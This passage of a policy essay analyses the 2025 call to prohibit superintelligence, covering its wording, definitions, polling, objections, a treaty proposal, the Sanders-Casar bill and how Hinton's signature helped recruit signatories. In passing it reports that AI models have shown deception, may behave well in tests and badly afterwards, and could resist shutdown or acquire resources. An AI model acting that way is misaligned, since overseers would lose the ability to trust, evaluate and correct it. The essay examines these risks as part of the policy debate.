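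Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further that month in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that they wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. But The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted that the United States and China were missing. Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

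On 9 November, governments and several large AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026). Testing could show that a system had crossed a red line, but the pledge falls far short of a treaty that forbids anything. Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if countries meet that schedule, the framework could arrive almost eleven months after the deadline that Hinton and the other signatories had set.

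## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

The Global Call for AI Red Lines left governments to decide what to forbid, but a month later Hinton signed a statement calling specifically for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released it on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared at 12:01 a.m. Washington time that day, so reporters probably had the text in advance. FLI's website now gives misleading dates of 27 March 2026 on the launch announcement and 22 September 2025 in its list of open letters.

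### The text and its two conditions

The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They do not want anyone to lift it before two conditions hold:

1. There is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control.
2. There is "strong public buy-in".

The note above these words in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is positive about AI tools but lists fears about superintelligence, from people losing their economic value and their freedoms to national security risks and human extinction. Like CAIS in 2023, FLI wanted to create common knowledge, this time of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". Unlike the 2023 statement, which named a danger but no remedy, the 2025 statement proposes a remedy and leaves the dangers to the note, so a person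 who worries only about mass unemployment can sign it.

The proposed prohibition covers development, so a company could not build a superintelligent system even in a sealed laboratory with no plan to release it. Both conditions must be met before the ban can be lifted, but the text does not require governments to lift it once they are met.

The signatories do not say who should impose the ban, who would check compliance, what the penalties would be or when it would start. The pause letter addressed AI labs and governments, but the 2025 statement is not addressed to anyone. Its audience is presumably governments, since only they can prohibit anything by law, but the signatories do not specify whether they want national laws or a treaty.

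It is impossible to say whether the first condition has been met, because the text does not specify which scientists count, whether they include employees of AI companies, or how many must agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% put the chance below 10%, which is 28 percentage points short if "broad consensus" means nine in ten researchers. A simple majority would mean the condition had already been met in 2023, which is surely not what the signatories had in mind.

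The scientists would also have to agree on a forecast, because they could study only systems weaker than superintelligence. Hinton and his co-authors had warned in *Science* that a model might behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

"Strong public buy-in" has the same gaps. It could mean a poll, an election or a referendum, in one country or in all of them. Austria gave the public a veto over a technology in 1978, when voters narrowly rejected starting up a finished nuclear power station, which never opened. FLI presumably wants the public to have that kind of power over superintelligence, but its statement doesn't specify what people would vote on or who would count the votes, both of which the Austrians knew.

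### A ban or a safety requirement

Two prominent signatories described the demand differently in the same announcement. Hardin quotes Stuart Russell as calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. FLI's Max Tegmark said of superintelligence that "experts want to ban it".

Tegmark is closer to the text, because a prohibition is a ban even if it can lapse. Russell's description fits the way governments treat medicines. A company may not sell a new drug until it has shown that it is safe, and nobody calls this a ban on drugs. But a drug company may develop and test its product before approval, and it knows which agency to apply to. Russell also leaves out the second condition, public support, which is separate from safety measures. Even if scientists agreed that a company's plans were safe, the company would still have to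 wait if the public opposed them.

Because the ban is conditional, people who disagree on whether it should ever end could all sign the statement. In the announcement, Yoshua Bengio explained what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". The actor Stephen Fry said superintelligence would by definition be a power people could neither understand nor control. If so, scientists could never honestly declare it controllable.

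### Where the line lies

FLI issued two definitions of superintelligence for the launch, and its pollster used a third. They differ in how many tasks the system must outperform humans at, and by how much.

Suppose testers give a new AI system 100 cognitive tasks. It beats the best human by a wide margin at 75 of them, including mathematics, programming and finding security flaws, and narrowly at another five. It loses at the remaining 20, including managing a team for a year.

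| Definition | Tasks the system must win | Margin | Would a ban cover the example system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's launch announcement | Most | Any | Yes, because it wins 80 of 100 |
| The note above the statement | Essentially all | Significant | No, because it wins only 75 by a wide margin |
| The description in FLI's poll | Virtually all | Significant | No, for the same reason |

The company would have to stop work under the announcement's definition, but could continue and sell the system under the note's. The note's definition is more likely the one people endorsed, since it appears directly above the sentence they signed.

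All three definitions depend on how many tasks a system can do well, regardless of how dangerous it is. The example system can find security flaws better than anyone alive and could do enormous damage, but a ban that followed the note would allow it because it is a poor manager.

A ban on development also has to work before anybody can test the system, because developers start a training run without knowing exactly how capable the result will be. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who publishes as thezvi, signed the statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he interprets it as forbidding any step that has a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. That is a sensible, practical reading, but someone would have to estimate this chance before each large training run, and the signatories propose neither a method for estimating it nor a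 limit on how high it may be.

### Who signed

The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. FLI recruited well beyond the AI specialists who had dominated the 2023 extinction statement:

- Politics: Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; and seven former members of the US Congress
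- Religion: Moore and Walter Kim, both evangelical leaders, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI
- The military: Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama
- Entertainment and public life: Fry, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musicians will.i.am and Kate Bush, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Prince Harry and Meghan
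- Business: Richard Branson and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak

The scientists included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who had all co-written the *Science* paper. Their judgment matters most on whether anyone knows how to control superintelligence, because signatories such as admirals and actors have no special insight into that. The famous signatories matter more for the second condition, strong public buy-in, because having both Bannon and Rice sign makes it harder to dismiss opposition to superintelligence as the cause of one party.

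Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The companies' chief executives did not, although Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the extinction statement. The proposed ban would have covered what FLI's note describes as the stated goal of many leading AI companies. The AI executives FLI listed as signatories, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, do not run frontier laboratories.

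The number of signatures grew quickly:

| Date | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Evening of 21 October 2025, before the launch | More than 800 |
| 22 October 2025 | More than 15,000 |
| Undated, in Mowshowitz's post | 32,214 |
| About 31 October 2025 | Almost 65,000 |
| Undated, on the statement's own page | 71,390 |
| 2026, after 24 March | 134,015 |

Two of these dates are inferences. In its newsletter, FLI gave readers three weeks to meet a deadline of 21 November, so the figure of almost 65,000 dates from the end of October. The list with the highest total includes a declaration from 24 March 2026, so FLI must have updated the list after that date. The count of 71,390 includes 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

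FLI says it verifies email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names. This process is stricter than the open form it used in March 2023. The latest signature total is more than four times the pause letter's.

### FLI's opinion poll

FLI published a poll alongside the statement to show public support for its position. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a survey panel. It weighted the answers to match the national population. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

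Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" might make discoveries far beyond those of human researchers, outmanoeuvre human organisations and improve itself. They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. They then said how it should be developed, choosing from answers that included never, only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, through normal business processes, and as quickly as possible.

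The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) highlighted three results:

- 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.
- 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, and 12% opposed strong regulation.
- 5% supported fast, unregulated development, which FLI called the status quo.

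The 64% figure combines two opinions. About 30% of respondents said "never", which Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports directly under its headline, and about 34% wanted to wait for proof of safety. FLI's launch announcement mentions only the wish for scientific agreement and attributes the full 64% to it. Both groups would presumably support a ban today, so 64% is a fair measure of current support for one. But only about a third of respondents chose anything like the statement's terms, which allow the ban to end. If the 30% never change their minds, public support for superintelligence cannot rise above 70%, and FLI has not said whether 70% would count as "strong".

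Tegmark went much further beyond what the 5% figure supports when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes everyone who was unsure, as well as the roughly 11% who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, which many people would call a race.

The 73% figure also needs careful interpretation, because respondents could support several approaches at once. Regulation "like software" came third in overall support, ahead of an immediate pause, which 64% supported. Governments regulate software quite lightly, so some respondents evidently supported both light regulation and an immediate pause.

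Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about current AI. Among high scorers, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. FLI concluded that people who know more want tighter safeguards. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and resist shutdown, and anyone who believes that has an obvious reason to be cautious. However, on a related question, 52% of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development.

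Independent polls support FLI's finding on regulation. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that Americans thought by 69% to 15% that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65% thought government had done too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Annenberg's sample is also better because it came from a probability-based panel, which recruits members at random. Neither question mentioned superintelligence or a ban, so the polls cannot confirm the 64% figure.

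The nearest check is a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, another group that works on AI policy. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters, recruited from online volunteers, to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Yet 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it.

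These answers are compatible. The ban in that survey would have stopped all progress beyond current systems, while the 82% were asked about something much closer to FLI's demand. The public seems to oppose uncontrolled superintelligence by a wide margin. Whether it wants a prohibition or would accept strict standards instead depends heavily on which options the pollster offers.

### Objections and replies

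Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, called the statement counterproductive and silly. His first complaint was that the signatories had endorsed a feeling and avoided the policy. He said any real version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign". Mowshowitz covered the argument Ball started in a post.

The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and work out the plan afterwards. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not have to define "child" or "labour" before calling for a ban. Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice. He is right, because an inspector can check a child's age, but nobody has an agreed test for how close a training run is to superintelligence. Still, his answer only shows that working out a plan will be hard,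 and Tegmark was defending the earlier step of establishing a shared goal.

Ball also said that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply demanded that nobody ever build superintelligence. He was troubled by the wording that allows it once it is safe, because he could not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, since he imagined that FLI had added the conditions to win over people like Ball. The conditions do create a problem, because scientists have to learn how to control superintelligence without building it, and much of what they would study to do so also makes AI more capable.

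A commenter under Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions. Most technologies probably did not meet them in advance. The signatories could reply that the people who first made fire and mobile phones did not warn that these might kill everyone.

Enforcing a ban is the harder problem. Ball argued that stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with almost unchecked power, and that this would be worse than the risk. One reply was that governments already ban unsafe technologies without creating such a body. Mowshowitz objected that Ball seemed to leave only one alternative, building superintelligence as soon as somebody could.

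Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz pointed out that Krishnan did not expect even human-level AI any time soon. If Krishnan was right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect the industry for several years. This reply to Krishnan works only if regulators can safely wait until a system is nearly superintelligent before they intervene.

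Competition between countries also makes a prohibition difficult. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). When the statement came out in October 2025, Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed it, responded to this kind of argument by saying that neither the United States nor China wins by building something it cannot control. He also noted that the two countries had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command. His point holds only if both governments believe that control would fail, because a government that expects to control its own system still has a strong reason to race.

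The last major objection is that a ban would forgo great benefits. In FLI's poll, 67% of respondents thought that solving all major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, answered that people want powerful tools for science and medicine, and that companies can build these without trying to replace humans. That is true of many tools, but nobody knows which discoveries would need a more general system. If superintelligence would cure cancer, millions of people would die for each year it was delayed, but a delay that removed a 10% chance of it killing everyone would save far more. The disagreement is about how large that risk is and whether waiting would reduce it.

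### A treaty to enforce the prohibition

Scher and colleagues set out to show how the prohibition could work in practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that regards extinction as the likely result of superintelligence. They propose an international agreement led by the United States and China, the only initial members of its governing council. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps two years.

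The agreement would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations in a run:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Only with approval, under monitoring and with approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is very low. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than ten times as much computation to train, and California's bill SB 1047 would have applied only to models trained with more than a hundred times the limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using such models, but no one could train another with that much computation.

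Scher and colleagues give several reasons for stopping so early. Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. They also want to halt before AI can automate AI research, because progress might then be too fast to stop. Their proposal is much closer to Krishnan's description than to Mowshowitz's. To prohibit superintelligence reliably, these supporters of a ban would stop companies from training new general-purpose models as large as those already on the market.

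The limits work only if inspectors can find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

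A rough calculation shows what that number achieves. At half its top speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶:

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

A small hidden cluster would therefore take two years to reach the upper limit. It would reach the lower one in about a week, so its owner could quite easily carry out a run without asking for the required approval.

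At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need constant physical access at first. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips could later do much of this checking and allow fewer inspections.

The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 243 (3⁵) times fewer in five years, or about 4 × 10²¹, which is below even the lower limit. Ordinary computers would eventually be enough for such a model. Some advances also come suddenly. By one estimate, the invention of the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress.

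The coalition would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines the inspections, but would exempt specialised work such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

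Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. If anyone still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then turn to "other means" of disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues compare such disruption to past interventions against violators of arms control, which suggests that the "other means" include sabotage or even military force.

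The agreement would probably last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a research field with years of success in making AI pursue the goals people intend, a consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These are a much more concrete version of FLI's first condition, but they omit its second, public support. World leaders would decide when to lift the restrictions.

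Scher and colleagues concede that their plan could help an authoritarian government, since it would centralise computing and track researchers. They argue that the current course is worse, because the first superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This argument depends on superintelligence being close, since someone who thinks it is fifty years away would expect the plan to bring fifty years of surveillance without any benefit in that time.

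They also acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The narrow deal on AI incidents that the two countries reached in 2026 is at least a step of that kind. But delay weakens their plan, because the plan relies on frontier AI needing thousands of specialised chips, and that assumption becomes less safe each year as algorithms improve.

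### A national ban

A March 2026 draft bill from Senator Bernie Sanders's office (2026), which would halt the building of AI data centres, quoted FLI's statement and attributed it to Hinton, Bengio and other technology leaders. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted the United States to act first on the prohibition itself. On 3 September, Sanders's office published *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which announced their bill to carry it out. They unveiled the bill on 23 September.

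The bill goes further than FLI's statement. Its ban on superintelligence would be permanent, with no conditions for lifting it. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. That department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

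Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The example system that outperforms people on 80 of 100 tasks would be illegal. A system that only equalled people might be too, though most researchers would not call it superintelligent. The Act's second test covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This test improves on FLI's definitions because it measures danger directly.

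The bill would also forbid "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or help design biological weapons. Developers have already observed some deception in leading models, so the bill, read strictly, could outlaw systems that millions of people use.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, reported by Common Dreams, found 68% in favour and 25% against. The poll covered the pause and the ban together, so it does not show how many would support the ban alone.

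The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same danger, declined to endorse it. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach" was needed.

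## How his signature was used to recruit others

Sanders's staff credited Hinton and other technology leaders with the superintelligence statement, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had organised. Campaigners had been using Hinton's name since May 2023 to persuade the public and, privately, to recruit other signatories. Press releases and headlines show the public use. The private use is harder to establish, and the best evidence for it is two short accounts of how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) collected names for the extinction statement.

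### The order in which CAIS asked people

In *Facing ai extinction*, Krueger (2023) wrote that in early spring 2023 the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter when a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone. Krueger wanted to know why more experts were not speaking up. About two months later, Jean-Pierre answered a question about the extinction statement seriously.

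CAIS found more than 350 people willing to sign. The text went first to a few high-profile AI experts, including Hinton, Roose reported. It then reached several major AI laboratories, where some employees signed.

Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, later explained the method on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. He had a sense of who would sign before any of their friends had, who would need two or three friends to sign first, and who would need seven. He asked people in that order over about a month. He thought the effort would have "completely failed" if he had emailed everybody at once. He called this a collective action problem, in which many researchers would be glad to speak as a group but would rather not speak alone.

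The order in which an organiser approaches people can change how many sign. Suppose an organiser wants signatures from 20 researchers. Three will sign an empty list, five want to see at least three names first, and the other twelve want to see at least seven. If the organiser asks the three first, then the five, then the twelve, the five see three names, the twelve see eight, and all 20 sign. If the organiser sends everyone the empty list at once, only three sign.

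Now suppose one of the first three refuses. The list has only two names when it reaches the group of five, who want three, so it stops there and the organiser loses 18 signatures. If a fourth researcher had also been willing to go first, the organiser would have lost only one.

How much Hinton's early signature mattered to CAIS depends on who else would have signed first. Bengio and Russell were other candidates, as both had helped FLI with the pause letter in March and were willing to speak about the dangers of AI alone. Hinton offered something they could not, because he had not joined the earlier campaign and had just left Google to speak freely.

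Roose's account establishes that Hinton saw the text early, but not that he signed first or that anyone signed because of him. Hendrycks's method works only if people learn who has already signed, so CAIS almost certainly shared names, probably including Hinton's. But Hendrycks did not mention Hinton on the podcast or describe what he told each person, and he declined to name the people who took longer than he had expected.

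The timing makes the effect even harder to isolate. CAIS spent a month asking people to sign, ending on 30 May, so it must have started around the time Hinton's resignation made the news. Anyone it approached in mid-May could have read about his fears in a newspaper, whether or not his name was on the list. Some people may not have cared who else had signed. Schneier said he signed because he thought the text set a low bar.

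### Why a respected name helps

Krueger told the Canadian parliamentary committee that years of silence had set back the public conversation about extinction. A young researcher who raised the subject alone risked appearing not to understand the technology. After Hinton had raised it, a sceptical head of department could still think the young researcher was wrong, but could hardly say that only people ignorant of neural networks believed such things.

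Hinton's signature also makes a statement more credible. A busy professor who receives an unfamiliar statement from an organisation barely a year old can use his signature to judge quickly whether it is serious. Readers can do the same. The writer of a forum post about the *Science* paper *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* noted that Bengio and Hinton were among its authors. The writer said the names should not affect anyone's view of whether the claims were true, but would affect how policymakers read them.

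Hinton's signature became common knowledge only after publication, when a researcher could mention extinction to a colleague and assume that the colleague also knew Hinton had signed.

The list's value as evidence depends on why people signed. If Hinton's name convinced them that AI could cause extinction, their signatures mostly repeat his judgment, and 350 names amount to far fewer than 350 opinions. The signatures still represent separate judgments if his name only convinced people that it was safe to say what they already thought.

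Hendrycks favoured the second explanation. He told Roose that many people in the field would express concern privately, and Krueger's account of the taboo is consistent with this. Both men organised the statement and would naturally prefer that explanation, but it is plausible for the machine-learning researchers, who could assess the argument themselves. It is less plausible for signatories from other fields. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, is among the first 50 names, and he presumably had to rely on people like Hinton for the technical question.

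### How the other two documents found their names

Much less is known about how the *Science* paper came to have 25 authors. Bengio and colleagues' own copy of the article lists Hinton second, after Bengio, and has asterisks beside the last two names, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann. These two probably did much of the organising, but neither has a published credit for recruiting the others.

Their careers suggest how they could have done it. Both took doctorates at Oxford under the same supervisor, Yarin Gal. OATML's *Jan Brauner*, a profile by their Oxford research group, lists several papers they had written together on measures against COVID-19. Mindermann then went to work under Bengio, the first author, at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, according to SCAI's *Sören MINDERMANN* (2025), so the pair could approach him directly.

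The extinction statement was another possible route. In the summer of 2023, anyone looking for prominent academics willing to put their names to a paper on extreme risks could consult its list of signatories. At least seven of the 25 authors are among the first 50 names on the Center for AI Safety's list: Hinton, Bengio, Dawn Song, Ya-Qin Zhang, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Gillian Hadfield. Krueger, who had proposed the statement, was also a co-author.

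Hinton may have invited colleagues himself. Five of the authors were researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto, where he was chief scientific adviser. But Hadfield, who was also at the institute, could have invited them just as easily, and so could Bengio, who knows most of the field. The shared affiliation shows that the authors had professional connections, but it doesn't show who invited whom.

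It is unclear how FLI reached the signatories of the superintelligence statement who had no connection to AI research. FLI had more than 800 names before the launch, so it must have approached many of them privately. Its list of open letters gives the statement's date as 22 September 2025. If FLI settled the text that day, it had about as long to gather its first names as Hendrycks had in 2023, but the date could be a clerical error.

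FLI may have reassured Steve Bannon or Prince Harry by showing them Hinton's name, but an evangelical leader or a retired admiral could oppose superintelligence without a computer scientist's backing. Anthony Aguirre of FLI said in Hardin's launch announcement that the AI companies were at odds with public opinion, with scientists' views on safety and with the moral judgment of religious leaders. Hinton's signature could support only the appeal to scientists.

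### How campaigners and newspapers displayed him

CAIS put Hinton first on its public list. The list is not alphabetical and is probably not in order of signing, since Hendrycks, who ran the campaign, is fiftieth. CAIS evidently ranked people by how much their names would impress readers. It described Hinton as an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. This was accurate but omitted his ten years at Google, which had ended that month. A reader who saw only the list would have thought he had worked only in academia.

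His credentials grew over the next two years. In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety called him a Turing Award winner and listed him and Bengio as the "top two most cited computer scientists". TIME also called both men Turing Award winners when the preprint of the *Science* paper came out that October. By May 2024, the University of Oxford was calling Hinton "the world's most-cited computer scientist". He won the Nobel Prize in October 2024. A later statement about AI systems that undermine their creators' control, reproduced in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, again lists him first, with "Turing Award Winner" and "Nobel Prize Winner" under his name.

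The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* gave the boldest description in October 2025, when it announced that the signatories of the superintelligence statement included five Nobel laureates and "the two most cited scientists of all time", presumably Bengio and Hinton. Two and a half years earlier, the comparison had been only with other computer scientists. Citation counts favour people who work in large, fast-growing fields with good databases. Hinton's count also reflects how often other researchers used his work on neural networks, and hardly any of them were citing him on the chance of extinction.

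News outlets did not always give Hinton the prominence that campaigners did. In May 2023 the Canadian business site The Logic named him first in its headline, *Hinton, Bengio, Altman sign letter warning of ‘risk of extinction’ from AI* (Hemmadi, 2023). But Meyer's headline in *Fortune* was about Sam Altman, the *New York Times* wrote of "industry leaders" and DW of "top AI executives". Editors outside Canada seem to have found the fears of people selling AI more newsworthy than Hinton's signature.

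By October 2025 the mix of signatories had become the selling point, and Hinton, a Nobel laureate, was the least surprising of them. Bloomberg Government's headline named Prince Harry before Hinton. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) opened with photographs of Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon, and named the same three as examples of who had signed. The Future of Life Institute encouraged this kind of coverage, asking in its newsletter who would have predicted that Bannon and Susan Rice would sign the same letter.

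### Checking that signatures were real

If people sign because of the names already on a list, a false name can lead real people to sign. It also gives critics an easy way to discredit the rest of the list.

Both problems threatened the pause letter of March 2023, for which FLI used an open web form. *Neuron Makers*, an online history of neural networks, calls the signature process an embarrassment. It reports that somebody entered the name of Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, and that several people on the list said they had never signed. A reader who had seen Xi's name there could no longer trust the others. Journalists also had an easier story to write, about who had really signed, when they should have been asking whether a pause was a good idea.

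CAIS checked signatures much more carefully two months later. People who used its online form had to verify a work email address, and CAIS published only names above a certain level of prominence, so a fake signature was unlikely to appear next to Hinton's. Its early private approach also reduced this risk, because staff had dealt directly with many of the signatories the press would name.

These checks delayed the addition of new names after the launch, when public attention was highest. The list still grew from more than 350 names to more than 500, the figure TIME gave in a profile of Hendrycks. FLI's form was better suited to showing that thousands of people agreed, but CAIS wanted to show that particular experts did, so a fake Hinton signature would have done more harm than the omission of a hundred little-known signatories.

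Verifying a signature confirms only that the person agreed to be listed. They may still disagree with some of the wording, as Schneier's regret over the word "extinction" shows.

### Yann LeCun and others whom the name did not move

Yann LeCun did not sign the extinction statement, despite his close ties to Hinton. He had worked under Hinton in Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher in the 1980s, and later shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio. He had already dismissed the premise of the pause letter.

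Yann LeCun wrote on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. He said it was too early to discuss how to make such systems safe until somebody had a basic design for AI as capable as a dog. He has also long argued that the wish to dominate others is a product of evolution and has little to do with intelligence, so people would have to build it into a machine and could choose not to.

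The first argument is much weaker now, because recent incidents with AI agents show that the question of control is not premature. The second argument is better, but it does not address the mechanism in the *Science* paper. A system with no wish to dominate anyone could still acquire money or resist shutdown to help it reach some other goal.

LeCun's refusal to sign matters because campaigners who rely on the Turing Award have to explain why one of the three people who shared it in 2018 disagreed. The award doesn't show which of the winners is right. One could suspect LeCun of defending his employer, since he ran AI research at Meta and none of its leaders signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had similar interests and did sign.

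Andrew Ng's response was milder. In his letter to readers, *Existential Risk?*, he said he really respected Bengio and Hinton, but wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk" of extinction. Their signatures led him to join the discussion, which was one of CAIS's aims, but did not change his mind.

Hemmadi noted that critics had accused Hinton of downplaying AI's discriminatory effects on women and people of colour. Seeing his name at the top of the list could also deter researchers who agreed with those critics. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Toronto AI company Cohere, had told The Logic the month before that science-fiction fears could draw attention away from real harms.

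The heads of the leading companies are the best comparison because they had the chance to support three texts that differed in their demands and in whether Hinton backed them.

| Text | Did Hinton sign? | What it asked AI companies to do | Did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No | Stop training the most powerful systems for six months | No |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Yes | Nothing specific | Yes |
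| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Yes | Stop developing superintelligence | No |

The May 2023 statement dropped the demand made in March and added Hinton's signature, so either change could explain why the three executives signed. By October 2025 Hinton also had a Nobel Prize, but that month's statement included a demand again, and the executives did not sign. His name was clearly not enough to make them accept a text that would restrict their companies. It is impossible to tell whether they would have signed in May 2023 without him, because nobody offered them the same sentence without his signature.

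### How the signatories compare with other AI researchers

If an organiser asks the most willing people first, the resulting list of signatories won't show what AI researchers in general think. Finding that out requires asking a broad group of them, including those who would never sign an open letter.

The largest attempt is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace, Jan Brauner and four colleagues. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about eight times the number who had signed the extinction statement at launch. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% (the figure Scher and colleagues cite) and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

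Judging by these numbers, Hinton and the other signatories were not a fringe. Around four in ten researchers saw a risk of at least 10%, and many others who put it at 2% or 5% could also have signed a statement that named no odds. LeCun's confidence looks less common. But the survey does not show that most researchers would have signed. Grace and her colleagues did not ask whether reducing the risk of extinction should rank alongside preventing nuclear war, and someone can think a disaster is possible without thinking that governments can usefully do anything about it yet.

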